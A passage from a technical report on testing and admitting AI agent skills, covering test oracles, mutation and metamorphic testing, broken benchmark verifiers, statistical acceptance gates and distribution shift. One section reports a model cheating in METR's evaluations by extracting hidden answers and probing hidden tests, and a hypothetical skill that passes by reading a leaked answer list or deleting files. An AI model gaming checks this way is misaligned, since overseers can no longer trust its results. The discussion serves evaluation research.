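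Writing tests that find real bugs is harder than writing plausible tests. Chu and colleagues report a comparison by Shang and colleagues, who trained models to write tests for Java programs with known bugs. A test succeeded if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one. The best model found 8 of 163 bugs, with a precision of 0.74%, meaning that about one in 135 failing tests revealed a bug. That model was small by current standards, so its results are a poor estimate of what newer models can do. Still, the low precision shows why someone should diagnose a failing test before blaming the skill.

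Meta's TestGen-LLM, an earlier system, filters out weak tests. According to Bhati, 75% of the test cases it generated for Instagram built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. Engineers accepted 73% of its recommendations at company testing events. Its filter kept only tests that passed on the existing program, which suits a team that wants to preserve the behaviour of code it already trusts. A newly written skill has no trusted behaviour to preserve, and the same filter would keep the test that archives the European invoice.

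### Writing the test without seeing the code

One remedy is to obtain the expected results from a source that does not depend on the skill. For the invoice skill, this could work as follows:

1. The firm writes down what it wants: archive every invoice issued before 1 April 2026, including those from European suppliers.
2. A person or a second model receives this request and the invoices, but neither the program nor the agent's explanation of it.
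3. The test writer records where each file should go, using the supplier's country to settle the date order.
4. The tester runs the skill and investigates every difference, since either the skill or the list could be wrong.

The 03/04/2026 invoice would now appear on the list as one to leave in place, and the skill would fail.

*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tried this with ten real bugs from a Java library. Five language models wrote oracles from a plain-language requirement without seeing the code, and their oracles agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program's behaviour. But the researchers had written each requirement by comparing the faulty program with its corrected version, so the models' instructions came from people who had seen the code, as Liang and colleagues point out. A firm that has not yet discovered the problem with European dates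 might not mention them in its request.

Where the information comes from therefore matters more than who writes the test. Liang and colleagues note that a description generated from faulty code carries the fault, even if the test writer sees only the description. But the same model can provide new evidence if it looks up the supplier's country in a separate record.

Limiting the test writer's access to the code can also cause false alarms. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) examined a small sample of generated oracles and found that some failed correct programs, either because the model had too little information about the code and guessed, or because it made a simple comparison needlessly complicated. Giving the test writer the skill's inputs and outputs, but not its internal logic, would avoid some of these false alarms.

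### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. The tester creates mutants, which are copies of a program that each contain one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant is detected if at least one test fails, and the mutation score is the share of mutants detected.

The five test files described earlier and the older A17.pdf already in the archive can serve as an example. The program is the version with the name collision fixed.

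| Change to the program | What happens in the test | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| "Before 1 April" becomes "on or before 1 April" | A19.pdf goes to the archive | Yes |
| The check for duplicate names disappears | The older A17.pdf disappears | Yes |
| The program ignores the year | Every file ends up in the right place | No |
| The program reads the day before the month | It stops at A17.pdf, because there is no month 17 | Yes |

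The score is three out of four, or 75%. The tests miss one mutant because all the invoices are from 2026. If the tester adds an invoice from 15 December 2025, the correct program archives it, but the mutant leaves it in the folder because December comes after April. The tests then detect all four mutants. A score of 100% is sometimes impossible because some changes have no effect. For example, replacing "before 1 April" with "on or before 31 March" gives the same result for every date.

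A model can also use surviving mutants to decide which test to write next, as in MuTAP, a system in Chu and colleagues' review. MuTAP's best version detected faults in 1,623 of 1,710 incorrect student programs, compared with 1,155 for Pynguin, a conventional test generator.

The last row of the table shows the method's limit. Reading the day first is correct for a European invoice, but these tests treat it as a fault. A perfect mutation score means that the tests detect the changes inserted into the current program, which may itself be wrong. Chu and colleagues cite work that found mutation scores useful for checking that a program still behaves as before, but unreliable when the tests came from buggy code and were supposed to expose its bugs.

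### Metamorphic testing

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer for any single input, but it is clear how two answers should relate. Metamorphic testing checks that relation. Suppose the firm's accounting system can export the same invoices with American or European dates. The tester doesn't need to know which ones belong in the archive:

1. Export the invoices with American dates, run the skill and record which ones it archives.
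2. Restore the sandbox to its starting state.
3. Export the same invoices with European dates and run the skill again.
4. Compare the two results, which should be identical.

The first export lists an invoice from 3 April as 04/03/2026, and the skill leaves it in place. The second export lists the same invoice as 03/04/2026, and the skill archives it. At least one of these decisions must be wrong, so the tester has found a fault without having to decide which one is wrong.

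The test catches a fault only if the fault would break the chosen relation. Changing the order of the files should not affect the result either, but the faulty skill would pass that test because it misreads the dates the same way both times. The conversion must also come from a reliable source. If the agent converted the dates itself, it could turn 03/04/2026 into 4 March and preserve its mistake.

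Liang and colleagues add that a relation holds only under certain conditions, and that a model can propose a plausible relation without establishing when it applies. In the example, both runs must start from the same invoices, so the tester resets the sandbox between them.

### Experts write faulty verifiers too

Careful human work does not remove the oracle problem. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects, and it uses hidden tests to decide whether a model's solution works. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken.

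An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Agents examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision on each, marking 200 as broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken. The engineers did not review the other 445 tasks, so their count would miss any broken ones among them.

Some tests rejected working solutions because they demanded details that the task description did not mention, while others checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers named low coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review found it in only 4.1%. Some descriptions left out a requirement or pointed to the wrong behaviour. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the full set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. This doesn't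 necessarily conflict with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

An overly strict test keeps a useful skill out of the library, but someone may notice the rejection and investigate. When a test checks too little, the result looks like any other pass, so nobody has a reason to look into it.

### When a shortcut passes the test

A gap in a verifier becomes more serious when an agent finds and uses it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this while trying to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task prohibited. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another,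 its intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

The result depended heavily on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

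METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in every case. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same harness, but other models cheat too. Bhati cites SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long programming tasks, on which 13.8% of runs exploited the scoring method.

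A shortcut that distorts a score in a benchmark can become a saved procedure in a skill library. Suppose the tester leaves the list of correct invoice locations inside the sandbox. The agent finds the list, moves the files accordingly and passes. A system that turns successful runs into skills might then save "find the list of expected locations and follow it". The skill would pass again on any test folder with such a list, including in a rerun of the original task. The firm's real folder has no list, so the skill would fail there or, worse, follow a file that resembles one. Li names this kind of verifier hacking as a characteristic failure at the admission stage.

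The tester can prevent this shortcut by keeping the list outside the sandbox and comparing it with the files only after the run. The log should also show which files the skill opened, so a reviewer can reject a pass that depended on something the real folder won't contain. A skill can also take shortcuts without seeing the list. If the verifier checks only that the old invoices have left the folder, the quickest and most harmful way to pass is to delete them.

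## How many test runs justify accepting a skill?

Even a perfect verifier can check only the runs it is given. If a written skill leads the agent to the right result 60% of the time, it will pass a single test more often than not. An admission test that requires three passes in three independent runs would let in about 22 of every 100 such skills (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216).

### What a clean record rules out

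Suppose a skill passes all of its n test runs. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of this is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A skill with any higher failure rate would pass every run less than 5% of the time. The table gives this bound and the chance that skills of different quality would pass every run.

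| Runs, all passed | Upper bound on failure rate | Skill that works 60% of the time | 95% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 63% | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.6% | 60% | 90% |
| 60 | 4.9% | Almost 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 5% |

Requiring ten clean runs keeps out nearly all skills that work only 60% of the time, but a skill that passes could still fail about one run in four. Requiring sixty gives a much tighter bound on the failure rate but rejects 95% of the skills that work 95% of the time. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling agent systems, recommends reporting both how often a gate accepts defective work and how often it rejects correct work. Both rates are needed because a gate that rejects everything never accepts defective work but is useless.

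The bound holds only if the runs are independent and the test tasks resemble those the skill will be used on later. Running the invoice program 300 times on the same five files meets neither condition. The program does the same thing each time, so 300 passes provide no more information than running it once on those files. A random sample of the firm's real invoices would be far more informative. If 5% of the firm's invoices come from European suppliers, with dates spread evenly over 2026, the skill mishandles about 3.8% of all invoices, and a sample of 60 has a 90% chance of including at least one that it mishandles.

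Written skills also need repeated runs on the same task, because the agent's behaviour varies. *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026), which describes a tool for testing the instructions developers write for coding agents, cites an experiment with GPT-4o on retail customer-service tasks. The agent solved about three in five tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than one in four on all of eight attempts. Giampieri also tested the same instructions twice on the same tasks, and the two pass rates differed by 3.3 percentage points.

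### Paired runs

Showing that a skill helps, or that an edited skill is better than the current version, requires a comparison, because a low failure rate alone doesn't show either.

Suppose the current version of a skill solves 60 of 100 tasks and an edited version solves 62. If the tester used a different set of 100 tasks for each version, the difference in success rates would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The 2-point gain would then be very weak evidence that the edit helped, because the edited version may have received easier tasks.

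Paired runs avoid this problem because both versions attempt the same tasks. Tasks that both versions solve or both fail don't show which is better. A win is a task that only the edited version solves, and a regression is one that only the current version solves. If the 2-point gain consists of 5 wins and 3 regressions, its standard error falls to about 2.8 points. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the variation in question-answering and mathematics benchmarks comes from differences between tasks, which pairing removes.

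The same gain could also come from 22 wins and 20 regressions. Pairing then adds little precision, because the standard error is still about 6.5 points. But the tester learns that the edited version failed a third of the tasks the current version solved, which can't be seen from the two averages.

### The SAGE rule

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) turns these counts into an acceptance rule. The name, which other systems share, is short for "statistical acceptance gate for self-evolving agents". SAGE builds on *SkillOpt* (2026), a system in which a model repeatedly edits a written skill. SkillOpt accepts any edit that raises the agent's score on a validation set, a set of tasks reserved for such decisions. It would therefore accept an edit with 22 wins and 20 regressions.

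Write w for the number of wins, ℓ for the number of regressions, and n_S for the number of tasks the current skill solves. SAGE accepts an edit only if it meets three conditions:

- w − λℓ > 0, where λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins it takes to make up for one regression.
- p < α, where p comes from a statistical test of the wins against the regressions, and α is the chosen significance level.
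- ℓ/n_S ≤ τ, which caps the share of solved tasks that the edit may break.

The test uses only the tasks on which the two versions differ. Let q be the probability that such a task is a win. On average, each one contributes q − λ(1 − q) to the weighted gain, which is positive only if q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). SAGE therefore asks how likely a result at least this good would be if q were exactly at that break-even point:

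p = Pr[Bin(w + ℓ, λ/(1 + λ)) ≥ w]

Here, Bin(m, q) is the number of successes in m independent trials that each succeed with probability q. Without an extra penalty on regressions, λ is 1 and the break-even point is one half, so each task is like a coin flip. With five wins and three regressions, there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely sequences, and 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 of them contain at least five wins. This gives p = 93/256 = 0.36, which is weak evidence. With eight wins and no regressions, only one of the 256 sequences has that many wins, so p = 1/256 = 0.004. If λ is 2, the break-even point rises to two thirds, and the same eight wins give p = 0.039.

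The calculation must include w itself. A text version of the SAGE paper prints the condition as strictly greater than w, which would give p = 0 for a single lucky win. The paper also gives p = 1 when there are no wins or regressions, which is correct only if w is included. *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (Shang and Yang, 2026) prints the same test with "at least".

The cap matters when an edit has many wins and many regressions. Suppose the current skill solves 60 of 100 tasks, and an edit has 30 wins and 12 regressions. With λ = 1, p is about 0.004, so the edit passes the test at α = 0.05. But it breaks 20% of the tasks the current skill solves, so a cap of 10% would reject it.

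If the evidence is unclear, SAGE keeps the current skill. A case from *ETA* (2026), a system for agents with a physical or simulated body, shows why this default is sensible. In 30 paired runs, a new playbook had one win and four regressions, and success fell from 13.3% to 3.3%. A two-sided test gave p = 0.375, which is too weak to establish that the playbook did harm. ETA still rejected the playbook because its gate required evidence of a gain.

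### What SAGE achieved

Wang, Xia and colleagues compared SAGE with SkillOpt's rule on five benchmarks: LiveMath, SpreadsheetBench, SearchQA, OfficeQA Pro and ALFWorld. They used four models, DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6. In every comparison, the same SkillOpt optimizer proposed the edits, and both gates had the same number of proposals and the same token budget.

SAGE lowered the regression rate, the share of previously solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks, in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and left it unchanged in the other. With DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 36.5% to 0% on LiveMath and from 42.8% to 0% on OfficeQA, but only from 4.8% to 3.7% on SearchQA. The final skill also scored higher with SAGE in all 20 combinations, by 8.73 points on average. DeepSeek-V4's LiveMath score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. A version with the paired comparison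 but no statistical test gained 6.20 points on average, and the test added the other 2.53.

These results favour SAGE, but the regression rates are hard to interpret. SAGE's rate was 0% in 13 of the 20 combinations. A gate that accepts no edits would also have a regression rate of 0%, and Wang, Xia and colleagues report neither the number of accepted edits nor the agents' starting scores. In some combinations, SAGE may have done better by leaving a decent skill unchanged while SkillOpt made it worse. That would still be a good reason to use the gate, but it would not mean the agent had learned anything.

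Chance also produces regressions. An agent that solves a task 60% of the time has a 40% chance of failing the next attempt, even if it has just succeeded with the same skill. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, compared repeated test runs of one unchanged skill. Between two runs, 1.9% to 7.8% of tasks switched between success and failure, depending on the benchmark and model. If SAGE's evaluation used one run per task, some of the regressions it counted were probably due to chance.

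The paper doesn't report the values of λ, α and τ, the sizes of the validation and test sets, or the number of repeated experiments. The researchers tuned the three settings on data outside the test set. SkillOpt's rule has no such settings, so part of SAGE's advantage may come from the tuning.

### Repeating each task

Running each task several times can help separate real regressions from chance. Giampieri's Cortex first tests a new instruction twice on each failing task that motivated it, and drops the instruction if nothing improves or the agent never uses it. It then runs every saved task three times with the instruction and three times without it. Cortex keeps the instruction only if it adds at least two passing runs overall and no task that previously passed every run fails one.

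This last requirement would often reject harmless instructions. Suppose an instruction has no effect on 26 of the tasks, and the agent passes each of them 95% of the time. There is a 97% chance that, on at least one of them, the agent passes all three runs without the instruction and fails at least one run with it. Cortex therefore repeats the affected tasks and rejects the instruction only if a task gets worse again. In this example, the repeat lowers the chance of a mistaken rejection to about 32%.

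In tests with known answers, Cortex kept none of the 20 useless or 5 harmful additions, but only 2 of the 4 useful ones. This is limited evidence that it can catch bad additions, because the agent never opened the useless ones or two of the harmful ones. Cortex tried the other three harmful ones mostly on tasks the agent already failed, where they could do little further damage.

### The optimizer's curse

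Testing many candidates and keeping the one with the highest estimate also makes that estimate too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why this happens in decisions generally. If every estimate contains some error, the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose error was favourable. In the paper's example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, even though no single estimate is biased.

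For skills, the estimates are validation scores. If k edits are no better than the current skill, Giummarra and colleagues approximate the apparent gain of the best one as

(σ/√n) × √(2 ln k),

where n is the number of validation tasks and σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences between tasks. More candidates raise the apparent gain, and four times as many tasks halve it. The formula is only a rough guide. For Smith and Winkler's three options, it gives 1.48 instead of 0.85.

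Giummarra and colleagues compared the gains from SkillOpt and GEPA, a similar system that edits prompts, with simulations in which no candidate was truly better. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on mathematics problems, SkillOpt gained 6.0 points on 50 validation tasks after trying 20 candidates. The best candidate in the simulations had a median gain of 6.2 points. On new problems, SkillOpt gained only 0.4 points. GEPA also gained 6.0 validation points, on a composite score, but with 100 tasks and only three full comparisons. Its gain was larger than 95% of the simulated gains, and accuracy on new problems rose from 85.2% to 90.8%.

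A large validation gain may not carry over to new questions. SkillOpt raised Qwen3.8-27B's validation score on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, from 0.620 to 0.776, but the model's score on new questions fell by 3.2 points.

Zhou and colleagues found the same problem on longer tasks, such as repairing a computer system through its terminal. They tested 16 skills that three optimizers had produced from the same hand-written skill. On average, the new skills scored 0.1 points higher than the original on the test tasks and used about 16% more input tokens. SkillOpt and GEPA had shown validation gains of 3 to 17 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When Zhou and colleagues simulated the optimizers' acceptance rules with candidates identical to the original skill, the candidates had a 56% to 94% chance of reaching those gains.

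*SkillOpt* reports the opposite: validation scores followed test scores as the skill improved. Both findings can be true, because selection errors matter less when there is more room for improvement. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-6-Luna to test SkillOpt and GEPA starting from a skill of only three words. On a benchmark of business workflows, test success rose by 18.3 points with SkillOpt and 19.4 with GEPA, reaching about the same level as when the optimizers started from the hand-written skill.

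### Why a validation set wears out

Repeated use of the same validation set makes the bias worse. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a validation set gives a fair estimate only if the thing under test does not depend on it. The first edit meets this condition, but the second builds on a skill that was accepted partly because it happened to suit those tasks. After many rounds, the skill may suit the validation set better than the work it is meant for. Their remedy is to limit how much each check reveals about the validation set. For example, a check might tell the optimizer only whether a result holds up, or give it a score with random noise added.

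Even if each edit must pass a statistical test, the risk of accepting a useless one grows with the number of edits tested. If 20 useless edits each have a 5% chance of acceptance and the tests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 64%. Wang, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE controls the error rate for a single comparison but not for a whole series.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how quickly bad edits accumulate. Small Qwen2.5 models solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed edits to their instructions, none of which offered a large gain. A rule that accepted any edit with a higher score let in 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of those edits brought no improvement on a separate set of 120 problems.

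PACE accepts far fewer changes. It starts each candidate with a total of 1, multiplies the total by 1.5 for every win and by 0.5 for every regression, and accepts the candidate if the total reaches 20. Eight straight wins give 25.6, which is enough, while five wins and three regressions give 0.95. A candidate that is no better than the current version has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can check the total after every task and stop early. With an ordinary test, each extra check would give the candidate another chance to pass by luck. However, PACE needs eight straight wins, whereas the exact test with λ = 1 and a fixed number of tasks needs only five for p to fall below 0.05.

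PACE's 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately. To cover a whole series, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) divides one error allowance among all the edits. For example, the first edit could get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, for a total below 5%. The fifth edit would have to pass at about 0.16%, which takes ten straight wins on the exact test. ZayxShawn tried another correction for many tests and found that it sometimes missed the one real improvement.

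Testing on fresh tasks avoids much of the problem. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) compares the current skill and each candidate on a new batch every round, so the validation tasks have not influenced the edits. This requires a steady supply of tasks that someone can grade.

### The price of strict acceptance

A strict test on a small validation set will reject many useful skills. Suppose one edit repairs 15% of tasks and breaks 5%, a real gain of 10 points. Another repairs 10% and breaks 10%, so it has no net gain. The table shows how often two rules would accept each edit after one paired run per task. The exact test uses λ = 1, α = 0.05 and no cap on regressions.

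| Rule | Validation tasks | Accepts the useful edit | Accepts the edit with no net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 30 | 86% | 42% |
| Exact test | 30 | 17% | 2% |
| Any higher score | 140 | Over 99% | 46% |
| Exact test | 140 | About 82% | About 3% |

Neither rule works well with 30 tasks. The exact test rejects nearly all useless edits, but it also rejects the useful one five times out of six. With 140 tasks, the exact test works well, but each comparison takes 280 runs. Adding tasks doesn't help the simple rule reject useless edits, because a useless edit still has an almost even chance of coming out slightly ahead.

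Requiring a candidate skill to score higher twice is a compromise that takes little extra testing. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, a rule that accepted any higher score let in 24% to 41% of unchanged skills. Requiring a higher score again in a second run of the validation set reduced this to 6% to 17% and still accepted 55% to 94% of the edits that truly solved two more tasks.

Testing in stages also saves runs. Shang and Yang test each new skill on six tasks, then 12, and finally 44, with paired runs at every stage. A skill that fails the first stage takes 12 runs, and one that reaches the last stage takes 124. They record the p-value but don't require it to be below a threshold. On ALFWorld, the accepted skills raised the success rate of the small model Qwen3-8B from 40.5% to 47.4%. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) puts the cost of SkillOpt's search on four benchmarks,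 including both proposing and testing edits, at $142.50, compared with about $1.60 per skill for a method in which a coding agent writes the skill from existing records.

Strict gates often leave the agent with nothing new. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent revised itself on four nights and kept an edit on only one, after five tests had clearly favoured that edit. But accepting more skills can lower performance. In *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), one gate accepted six of 12 proposed skills, while a stricter gate accepted one. Each of the six had passed its own check, but together they lowered performance by an average of 1.38 percentage points.

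How strict the test should be depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose the invoice skill saves five minutes each time it works, and each failure takes 20 minutes to fix. The skill is worth using if it fails less than 5/(5 + 20) = 20% of the time, and 14 clean runs on representative folders are enough to put the upper bound on its failure rate below that. If a failure takes four hours to fix, the limit drops to about 2%, and the tester needs 146 clean runs.

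## Why can a skill pass in the sandbox and fail in use?

A skill that passes 146 test runs without a failure probably fails less than about 2% of the time, but this estimate applies only to work that resembles the tests. The invoice skill could pass thousands of runs on American invoices and still misfile a German one.

### What the tests cover

Let f(s, c) be the probability that skill s fails in context c. If Q(c) is the share of real use that happens in context c, the skill's overall failure rate in use is

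F_Q = Σ Q(c) f(s, c).

The tester samples contexts from some other mix, P, and therefore estimates F_P. The total variation distance measures how far apart the two mixes are:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|.

This is the share of probability that someone would have to move to turn one mix into the other. It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no context in common. Because f always lies between 0 and 1, the error from testing on the wrong mix can't exceed this distance:

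|F_Q − F_P| ≤ TV(P, Q).

The error reaches the limit if the skill always fails in contexts that are more common in use than in the test and never fails in contexts that are more common in the test.

Suppose again that 5% of the firm's invoices are European and the tester tried the invoice skill only on American ones. The distance between test and use is 0.05, so a skill with no failures in the test could mishandle up to 5% of invoices in use. This skill mishandles 3.8%, as calculated earlier. But each run handles a whole folder. If a folder holds 20 invoices, about 64% of folders contain at least one European invoice, which raises the distance to 0.64, and the skill mishandles at least one invoice in 54% of folders.

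Testers often know even less about the contexts they have missed. Suppose a skill fails 2% of the time in contexts that make up 85% of its use, and nobody has tried it in the other 15%. If u is the failure rate in those untested contexts, the overall rate is

F = 0.85 × 0.02 + 0.15u = 0.017 + 0.15u.

Since u could be anything from 0 to 1, F lies between 1.7% and 16.7%. More runs in the familiar contexts would not narrow this range, because even proof that the skill never fails there would leave F between 0% and 15%. But ten clean runs on a random sample of the neglected contexts would put the 95% upper bound on u at 26%, which lowers the upper limit for F to about 5.6%.

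These calculations depend on which contexts the tester counts as the same. If every difference counts, no sandbox run has the same context as a real one, since a dummy archive is not the firm's archive. The distance is then always 1 and the bound is useless. The tester therefore has to ignore some differences. Whoever tested the invoice skill ignored the supplier's country, a mistake they could not have found from the test results.

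### Ariane 5

Software that works in one context can fail in another, as it did on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The rocket's inertial reference units, which track its position and motion, ran software from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number stayed within that limit on Ariane 4's flight path. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit and the conversion failed.

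The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down just before the active one. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and turned the engine nozzles so far that the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence.

According to the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The specification for the units did not include the new rocket's trajectory, and engineers tested the whole guidance system with simulated units instead of real ones. Investigators later reproduced the failure by running the actual software with data from the flight, so a ground test with the right inputs would have found it.

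### What a mocked service leaves out

Engineers at Ariane had a simulation of the component that failed. Mocked services create the same problem for skills, but they affect some skills more than others. In *SkillsVote*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) profiled more than a million open-source skills. Their rubric helps distinguish these skills by recording how much each one depends on outside services, how far it writes beyond its own inputs, and whether a sandbox can control its environment. The table applies the rubric's three levels of outside dependence to office work.

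| Level | Example | What a mock preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline: needs no network or live service | Archive old invoices | No mock needed, since copied files will do | Little, if the copies are representative |
| Online: may need the public network or services without a login | Look up today's exchange rate | The form of the reply | The site's present layout, delays and outages |
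| Secured: needs credentials, a logged-in session or a private service | Pay an invoice through the bank | The order of the steps and the form of the confirmation | Whether the bank accepts this login, this payee and this amount |

A test against a mocked bank can show that the payment skill enters the amount in the right field, but the mock leaves out the property the firm most needs to know about.

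A skill that changes system packages, services or network ports falls into the rubric's widest write scope, "system". A container may also fail to show what such a skill does to the real machine, whereas a skill that only reads files or writes to a project folder is easy to contain.

Liu and colleagues build test tasks only for skills that pass a verifiability check, which excludes skills that depend on personal preference, an open-ended outside world or special hardware. A library that requires a sandbox pass would have to leave these skills out or accept weaker evidence for them.

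Robotics researchers have the longest experience with substitutes for the real setting. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) reviews programs that language models write for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers. A simulator makes repeated trials practical, but researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes there also works on the physical machine. Part of the difficulty is that a verifier in a simulator can read the exact position of every object, while a real robot has to infer it from camera images.

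### How relevant skills cause failures

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, found very few failures caused by agents loading the wrong skill. They compared paired runs and attributed a functional failure to a skill if the run with that skill failed and a reference run passed. The reference run used either no skill or another skill with a similar purpose.

The tasks came from SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench, a similar benchmark for programming. To widen the comparison, the researchers added up to five similar skills from public marketplaces for each skill in the benchmarks. They found 315 candidate failures. After removing duplicates, cases with thin evidence and probable verifier errors, they sorted the remaining 125 by cause.

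| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required element done wrongly | 46 | The task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, and the agent gave a fraction, 100 times too small |
| Required element left out | 36 | An example in the skill showed search settings but no model settings, and the agent made only the search settings adjustable |
| Procedure too long to finish | 4 | Setup and checks used up the agent's budget |
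| Result in the wrong place | 24 | The agent followed the project's usual layout instead of the path in the task |
| Environment mismatch | 13 | The agent tested its work with a newer copy of a library than the verifier used |
| Skill unsuitable for the task | 2 | A skill for building applications led the agent to omit files that a library-maintenance task required |

The first three rows make up the 86 implementation faults. In most of these faults, the skill covered the right subject, but the agent treated the skill's examples or defaults as requirements of the task. A sandbox test can easily miss this. For example, a formula that returns a fraction passes any test whose correct answer is a fraction.

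Only 38 of the 125 cases compare the failed skill with a run that used no skill. In the other 87, the successful run used a different skill, which is weaker evidence of harm because it shows that a better skill existed but not that the agent could have managed alone. Implementation faults account for 69 of those 87 cases (79%), but only 17 of the 38 cases without a skill in the reference run (45%). In the remaining 21 of the 38, the cause was a wrong location, environment or scope.

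Each comparison is also between two single runs, so chance may explain some of the failures. All runs used Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenCode harness, and another model might make different mistakes. The researchers looked for failures, so their counts show how skills fail but don't measure how often.

A skill can also make an agent less efficient without making it fail. Dong and colleagues found 182 pairs of runs in which both passed, but the run with the skill used more tokens and more time, and at least one of these more than doubled. The most common cause, with 67 cases, was excessive testing and checking after the main work was done. An admission test based only on the final result would pass the skill in all 182 pairs.

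### The same skill with another model or harness

If skills fail by steering an agent away from what it would otherwise do, their effect should depend on the agent. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 98 public programming skills and four combinations of model and harness. For each skill, a model wrote ten requirements set in a real software project, and tests for each requirement. Each combination attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without it, giving 3,920 pairs of attempts.

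On average, the skills raised the share of checks passed from 76.6% to 76.9%. Six skills had a statistically significant overall effect, four of them helpful and two harmful. With a 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about five such results among 98 skills with no effect, so some of the six may be noise. The two largest effects, a gain of 17.7 percentage points and a loss of 17.0, look real because each had the same direction in all four combinations.

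For the other skills, the result with one combination barely predicted the result with another. Correlations between combinations ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. Even with the same model, Kimi-K2.6, the effects of 40 skills changed sign between the Codex and Claude Code harnesses.

Han and colleagues conclude that a skill's usefulness depends on the agent. Their correlations alone cannot establish this, because single runs measure small effects poorly. If no skill had any effect and chance alone decided whether each result was positive or negative, about six skills would look helpful in all four combinations and about six harmful in all four. The actual numbers are six and five. Whether the results vary because of differences between agents or because of chance, a small gain measured once with one agent is no reason to expect a gain with another.

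A skill for the testing tool Vitest gives clearer evidence, because the researchers could see what changed. Vitest was not installed at the start. Codex with GPT-5.4-mini installed it for four of the ten requirements without the skill and for all ten with it, and its score rose by 41.3 points. The other three combinations of agent and model already installed Vitest for nine or ten requirements without the skill, so they had little need for the step it supplied. Their scores changed by between −9.5 and +8.0 points, with no statistically significant effect.

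*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of three models and three harnesses on 87 tasks. On 32 of the tasks (36.78%), the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Chance probably explains part of this, since nine combinations give each task many chances to show both a gain and a loss. But the study also describes agents struggling to carry out or adapt a procedure that the skill recommended, which made the guidance a burden.

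Stronger models may gain less from the same skill library. In the SkillsVote experiments, a fixed library of about 10,000 selected skills raised GPT-5.2's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 51.1% to 54.8%. With the same library, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 79.8% to 78.1% overall and from 72.1% to 62.1% on the hard tasks. Skill test results may therefore not hold after a firm upgrades its model.

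### When the task changes and the skill does not

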